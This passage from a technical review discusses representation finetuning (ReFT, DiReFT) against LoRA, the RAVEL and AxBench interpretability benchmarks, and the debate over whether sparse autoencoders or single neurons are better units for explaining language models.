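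They made that diagnosis, however, using a simpler edit that rescales every activation and adds an offset, including at the tokens the model generates. LoReFT edits only prompt tokens, so errors cannot build up in quite the same way. To fix the problem, they trained on the openings of solutions, edited only the first tokens of the answer and limited the size of the edit. This method's average score was higher than LoRA's in all ten comparisons, though often by less than a point, so activation edits can work for maths.

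Lanpouthakoun and colleagues tested the effect of editing only the prompt more directly, by training DiReFT and LoRA with and without edits to the generated tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, restricting rank-16 DiReFT to the prompt lowered its score from 52.7 to 49.3. When the models had to write texts of a requested length, up to 20,000 tokens, prompt-only LoRA controlled the length about as well as ordinary LoRA, but prompt-only DiReFT did worse than unrestricted DiReFT. These results support the group's original explanation for ReFT, though it evidently does not apply to every prompt-only method.

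### Use of pyreft and later variants

The group released its code as pyreft, a library built on pyvene. With a few lines of code, users can wrap a Hugging Face model, train the edits and upload them. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a survey of steering methods, rates ReFT highly for reliability and generality, but bases those ratings on the original paper's results. It also notes that users need some expertise to choose layers and token positions.

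Other researchers have mostly used ReFT as a starting point or a baseline. *Enhancing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Critical Representation Fine-tuning* (2025) adds a way to find the activations most worth editing, and reports a 3.8% improvement over ReFT on GSM8K. *Representation Finetuning for Continual Learning* (2026) applies the method to image models that learn tasks one after another. *RefusalGuard* (2026) keeps the LoReFT formula but constrains the edit, because an ordinary edit can disturb the part of the activation that makes a model refuse harmful requests. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) still treats rank-4 LoReFT as a competitive baseline. Potts's group later reduced the method to a single direction, called ReFT-r1, for its AxBench benchmark.

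ReFT's small parameter count, its original selling point, matters less than it did, because LoRA can also be made small. At rank 1, LoRA trains roughly as many parameters as DiReFT does at rank 8 to 16, and *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) experiments with far smaller members of the LoRA family. Unlike ReFT's edits, LoRA's changes can also be merged into the model's weights. ReFT edits only some tokens, whereas a weight matrix treats every token alike. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) accordingly classes ReFT among the methods that extend the network. ReFT adds little running time, about 0.05 seconds for a 256-token answer with edits at ten layers.

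Merging isn't useful when a company uses one shared model to serve many users, each with their own finetuned version. In a simulation with 512 such versions of Llama 3.1 70B, Lanpouthakoun and colleagues got 1.9 times as many tokens per second from prompt-only DiReFT as from ordinary LoRA. Prompt-only LoRA was almost as fast, at 1.87 times, so nearly all of the gain at this scale came from applying the changes only to prompt tokens. DiReFT's lead over prompt-only LoRA was clearer on smaller models.

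### Control is weak evidence about mechanism

The group argued from its 2024 results that if edits in a small subspace spread over many neurons can make a model follow instructions in general, this is "a serious challenge" to studying neurons one at a time.

The inference is weak because a direction is a weighted mixture of many coordinates, and the usefulness of the mixture does not show that the individual coordinates are meaningless. LoReFT also acts on the residual stream, whereas work on single neurons mostly concerns units inside the feed-forward layers. The group conceded that ReFT might work by creating new causal pathways or by changing the strength of existing ones. The same difficulty arose with dormant pathways in the dispute over DAS. It is worse here because LoReFT's training does not include a test of the edit against a hypothesis about the unedited model.

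An experiment in the appendix of *ReFT* illustrates why finding a direction by training an edit doesn't show what the model used that direction for before. The group trained a single constant edit, with 4,097 parameters, at one layer and on the last token of a short prompt. The edit made LLaMA-7B recite the first 2,048 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The book was probably in the model's training data, so the edit may only have triggered recall. But similar edits also made the model reproduce sequences of up to 128 random tokens, which it could not have memorized beforehand. Training the edit must have stored that information in it.

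In another, more encouraging experiment, the group divided a rank-8 subspace in two, trained one half to continue English text in German and the other to follow English instructions, and then switched on both. The model answered questions with lists of advice in German, a combination it had not been trained on. This suggests the halves had somewhat separate functions, but the group reported only a few examples and no scores.

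Adila and colleagues give a theoretical reason for caution about treating ReFT's success as evidence of where a model stores particular concepts. They show that, for small changes, editing the activations that enter a feed-forward layer has nearly the same effect as changing the layer's weights, except for those in its last matrix. Editing the layer's output can imitate changes to that matrix. To that extent, ReFT and LoRA make similar changes to a model, and researchers don't treat LoRA's success as evidence of this kind.

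## Benchmark comparisons with sparse autoencoders

The group also built two benchmarks that compare SAEs with its own supervised methods. RAVEL (2024) measures whether a method can find the part of an activation that holds one fact and nothing else. AxBench (2025) measures how well a method can detect a concept in text and make a model write about it. SAEs did badly on both benchmarks, and researchers have since debated how much those results mean.

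### RAVEL

A language model's activation for "Paris" encodes the city's continent, country, language and time zone together. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether interpretability methods can change one of these attributes without changing the others.

The researchers give Llama2-7B the base prompt "Paris is in the continent of". The method under test has identified a part of the residual stream that supposedly stores the continent. At the last token of "Paris", the researchers overwrite this part with its value from the source prompt, "Tokyo is a large city". If the method identified the right part, the model outputs "Asia". The researchers then make the same swap in "People in Paris speak", where the output should still be "French". If it changes to "Japanese", the chosen part also stores the language.

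The Cause score is the share of swaps that give the target attribute the source's value. The Isolation score is the share of swaps that leave another attribute unchanged, averaged over all the other attributes. The final score is the average of the two. For example, if swaps give cities the source's continent 80% of the time and preserve their other attributes 60% of the time, the final score is 70.

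Ordinary DAS trains only for Cause, so Huang and colleagues introduced multi-task DAS, whose training loss also includes the average error on the attributes that should stay the same. They also trained a mask that selects individual coordinates of the activation instead of directions. The data covers about 6,800 entities, which are cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The table gives scores on entities and on prompt templates that were absent from training.

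| Method | Use of labels | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole activation | None | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE | Only to choose features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Multi-task mask over coordinates | Trained for Cause and Isolation | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | Trained for Cause | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | Trained for Cause and Isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An intervention that changes nothing would average about 50, not zero, because the researchers mostly tested facts that Llama2-7B gets right. It would get about 0 for Cause and 100 for Isolation. The SAE scored slightly below this baseline of 50, and multi-task DAS scored about 10 points above it on new entities.

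The comparison also favors multi-task DAS, which was trained directly on the two quantities that make up the score. The SAE was small, with 16,384 features for an activation of 4,096 numbers, and it learned them without labels from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences per entity type. Huang and colleagues then used a probe to choose the features that best predicted each attribute, despite the group's warning that a model may not use the information a probe finds. An SAE also reconstructs activations imperfectly, so every swap introduces some error. The result shows that training on labelled swaps beats a small SAE combined with a probe, but it is weak evidence of what a larger SAE with better-chosen features could do.

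RAVEL's findings about the model itself are less vulnerable to this problem. Intervening on the direction that ordinary DAS found for a city's continent also changed the city's time zone 62% of the time. Multi-task training largely removed these side effects, but it could not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs despite their different training objectives, which suggests that Llama2-7B stores those attributes together.

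### RAVEL in later benchmarks

SAE researchers Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included a modified version of the test among the eight metrics in *SAEBench*, and applied the suite to more than 200 SAEs. They replaced the probe with a learned mask that selects SAE features for Cause and Isolation together, so that the SAE gets the same kind of supervision as multi-task DAS. They also switched to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and kept only cities and Nobel laureates, with three attributes each.

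In this version, multi-task DAS combined with a mask scored 0.87, which Karvonen and colleagues treat as a practical upper reference. In Chanin's 2026 audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, a widely used Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.706. SAEs can therefore do much better than nothing on RAVEL, but they still score clearly below the DAS combination. Part of the gap may come from training time, since the DAS combination trained for ten passes over the data and the SAE mask for two. It is also unclear how much the new selection method helped, because the model, the SAEs and the attributes changed as well.

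The best SAEs on RAVEL were usually Matryoshka SAEs, in which nested portions of the dictionary must each reconstruct the activation. They reconstruct activations slightly less accurately than some other designs, so a developer who compared SAEs only on reconstruction would not have chosen them. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baseline methods beat SAEs on several of the eight tests.

In Chanin's audit, RAVEL's average score varied by only 0.2% across five runs on the same SAE, so even a difference of 0.004 between two single runs is meaningful. The Cause score alone varied by 2.8%, so Isolation must have moved in the opposite direction to keep the average steady. The mask apparently balances the two scores slightly differently in each run. RAVEL's average was also one of only seven measures, out of 34, that reliably distinguished similar Matryoshka SAEs. By contrast, two other SAEBench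 metrics can get worse as an SAE trains, and Chanin recommends dropping them.

The audit could not establish whether a higher RAVEL score means a better SAE. Chanin checked other metrics on synthetic activations whose true features are known, but those activations contain no information about cities or languages for RAVEL to test. Developers still use RAVEL. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports it as one of its two main results on language-model activations.

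A separate benchmark, *MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), supports the original ranking. It compared methods for locating the variables of a hypothesised algorithm. DAS did best, and SAE features were no better than the raw coordinates of the activation. This is not independent confirmation, because Geiger, who co-led the work, also invented DAS. Mueller, however, later co-wrote a defence of SAEs for steering.

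DAS was soon challenged in a competition on the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from methods with non-linear components. These gains are harder to interpret than a gain from a rotation would be, because Sutter and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible map can fit any algorithm to a network.

### AxBench

RAVEL concerns facts with a single right answer. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) instead uses open-ended text, covering 500 concepts and two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The concepts come from labels that Neuronpedia, a public website, gives to the features of Gemma Scope SAEs. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts containing each concept, and the supervised methods were trained on 144 examples per concept, half of them without it.

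In the detection test, each method scores new texts for the presence of the concept. The result is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Some of the texts without the concept are deliberately difficult, such as ones that use a related word in a different sense.

In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method pushes it towards the concept. Another language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a single 0 makes the score 0. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5. Wu and colleagues chose this measure because strong steering tends to damage the answer, and a method shouldn't get credit for fluent text that ignores the question.

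The simplest supervised method is difference-in-means. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, then adds a multiple of the result to the model's activations. ReFT-r1, the group's new method, learns a single direction w that has to do both jobs. For the activation h at each token, it computes a detection score

a = max(0, h · w)

During training, ReFT-r1 averages the k highest scores in the text to get m, then adds m·w to every activation h. If k = 2 and the scores are 0, 3, 0, 5 and 1, then m is 4. Gradient descent adjusts w so that this edit makes texts with the concept more probable. A penalty discourages scores outside the top k, such as the 1 in this example. At test time, ReFT-r1 steers by adding a fixed multiple of w, as difference-in-means does with its own vector.

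| Method | Detection | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, using the public labels | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, features chosen with training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting, in which a language model writes an instruction to include the concept, was the best way to steer. ReFT-r1 came close on the smaller model, scoring 0.633 to prompting's 0.698 in the earlier of the two layers tested. Prompting worked much better on the larger model, scoring about 1.07, while ReFT-r1 scored at most 0.630. The results were therefore as discouraging for the group's own kind of steering as for SAEs, and Wu and colleagues called them "sobering evidence".

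For the second SAE row in the table, Wu and colleagues ignored the public labels and chose, for each concept, the feature whose activations best separated the training texts. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the SAE often did contain a feature that tracks the concept, under another label, but steering did not improve. The linear probe had an even wider gap, with nearly the best detection and almost the worst steering, so a direction that recognises a concept does not necessarily make the model produce it.

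However, a detection score above 0.9 is weak evidence that a method has found something deep in the model. A classifier that only counts words, with no access to the model's activations, reached 0.914, so much of the test must be solvable from GPT-4o-mini's choice of vocabulary.

### The defence of SAEs

Wu and colleagues partly blamed the labels. Automatic labelling tends to describe individual words and miss broader concepts, and a feature with a bad label will fail even if it is useful for something else. For the smaller model, they also had to use SAEs trained on the version of Gemma without instruction tuning, because no others were available.

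In May 2025, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov offered a more specific explanation for the steering result in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They found that the texts that activate a feature are a poor predictor of how well it steers, and that its effect on the model's output is a much better one. Choosing features by their effect on output closed most of the gap with the supervised methods. This is consistent with the results in the AxBench table, for which Wu and colleagues had used labels to choose features by the texts that activate them.

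SAEs often split one concept into several features, so using one feature per concept may also put them at a disadvantage. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several tasks, that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best approach for steering. Its results suggest that including related features for the same concept helps.

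In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) replaced the automatic labels on SAE features with user-written tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched each feature to the tags on the posts where it was active, dropped rare tags and features with little influence on the output, and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag. On several of the sites, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting.

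This shows that some SAE features steer far better than the AxBench average suggests, but not that SAEs match LoRA on the same task. AxBench fixes the concepts first and tests each method on all of them, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen searched for concepts that the SAE handles well and compared the result with LoRA's earlier score on different concepts. Their tags were also simpler, and prompting also scored higher on them. They present choosing a separate steering strength for each feature as a departure from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues had also done this for each concept.

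Simpler tags cannot fully explain the selected features' advantage, because in Jørgensen and Hansen's tests these features also steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels. Removing the filter for influence on the output made only a modest difference, which is surprising given Arad and colleagues' results. Jørgensen and Hansen value SAE steering as a way to check whether a feature's label is right, but they do not recommend it for products because they regard it as controlled damage to the model.

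Researchers still disagree about whether it is fair to judge an unsupervised method on concepts named in advance. If a user already has a name and 144 examples, difference-in-means takes little compute and there is little reason to train an SAE. But ReFT-r1 cannot be trained for a concept nobody has thought of. Wu and colleagues accept this limitation and describe the two approaches as complementary. Neither RAVEL nor AxBench measures how well a method discovers concepts, so poor scores on them do not refute the main argument for SAEs.

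But AxBench is still relevant to discovery. Its concepts came from the SAEs' own published labels, so the SAEs had supposedly discovered them. A researcher who browses a feature dictionary for something unexpected relies on those labels, and the increase in detection from 0.695 to 0.917 shows that they often point to the wrong feature.

### Are single neurons so bad?

SAEs and DAS share the premise that single neurons are poor units of explanation. Huang and colleagues presented their results as evidence for "going beyond neuron-level analyses". Their best support is the comparison between the multi-task mask, which selects single coordinates, and multi-task DAS, which selects directions. Both used the same labels and objectives, and on new prompts the mask scored 53.9 and multi-task DAS scored 65.6.

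In 2026, several researchers, including two from the group, challenged the premise. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in the feed-forward layers are as sparse a set of features as SAE features. They used these neurons to trace the parts of a model that cause a given behaviour, without first training an SAE.

The argument reached a much wider audience in October, when Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis. A neuron in an early image model had become the standard example of a neuron that mixes unrelated things, because it responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata says it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. He also claims that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main function, if one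 treats positive and negative activations separately.

Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), followed in November. In one open model, keeping only the most active 8% or so of the neurons in the parts selected for each token raised prediction error by just 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a blogger writing as inneratom-ai (2026) then measured how many neurons 23 models needed to keep the increase in error at that level. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. A complete explanation of a large model is therefore longer, even if every neuron in it is easy to describe.

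Work from Anthropic's fellowship programme supports a narrower claim than Cammarata's. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the model's output and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. A neuron can still serve different purposes on different occasions. For example, one neuron adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking program and for a Gospel writer. In the second part, they report that selected neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labels.

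According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Potts considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the non-profit Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models.

The older and newer results conflict less than the slogans used to summarize them. RAVEL, like LoReFT, works on the residual stream, so its "neurons" are coordinates of that stream. The 2026 work studies hidden units in the feed-forward layers, each of which adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the stream. That vector is spread over many coordinates, so a unit can have a clear role even if no single coordinate does. RAVEL's evidence against using individual coordinates as units of analysis therefore stands, but the group's broader conclusion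 about neurons went beyond what it had tested.

A readable neuron also does not amount to an isolated fact. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts. Making a model place Paris in Asia without changing the language it associates with the city would presumably require changing a well-chosen group of neurons. RAVEL's published comparison covers only the residual stream, so it cannot show whether such a group would do as well as a direction found by DAS.
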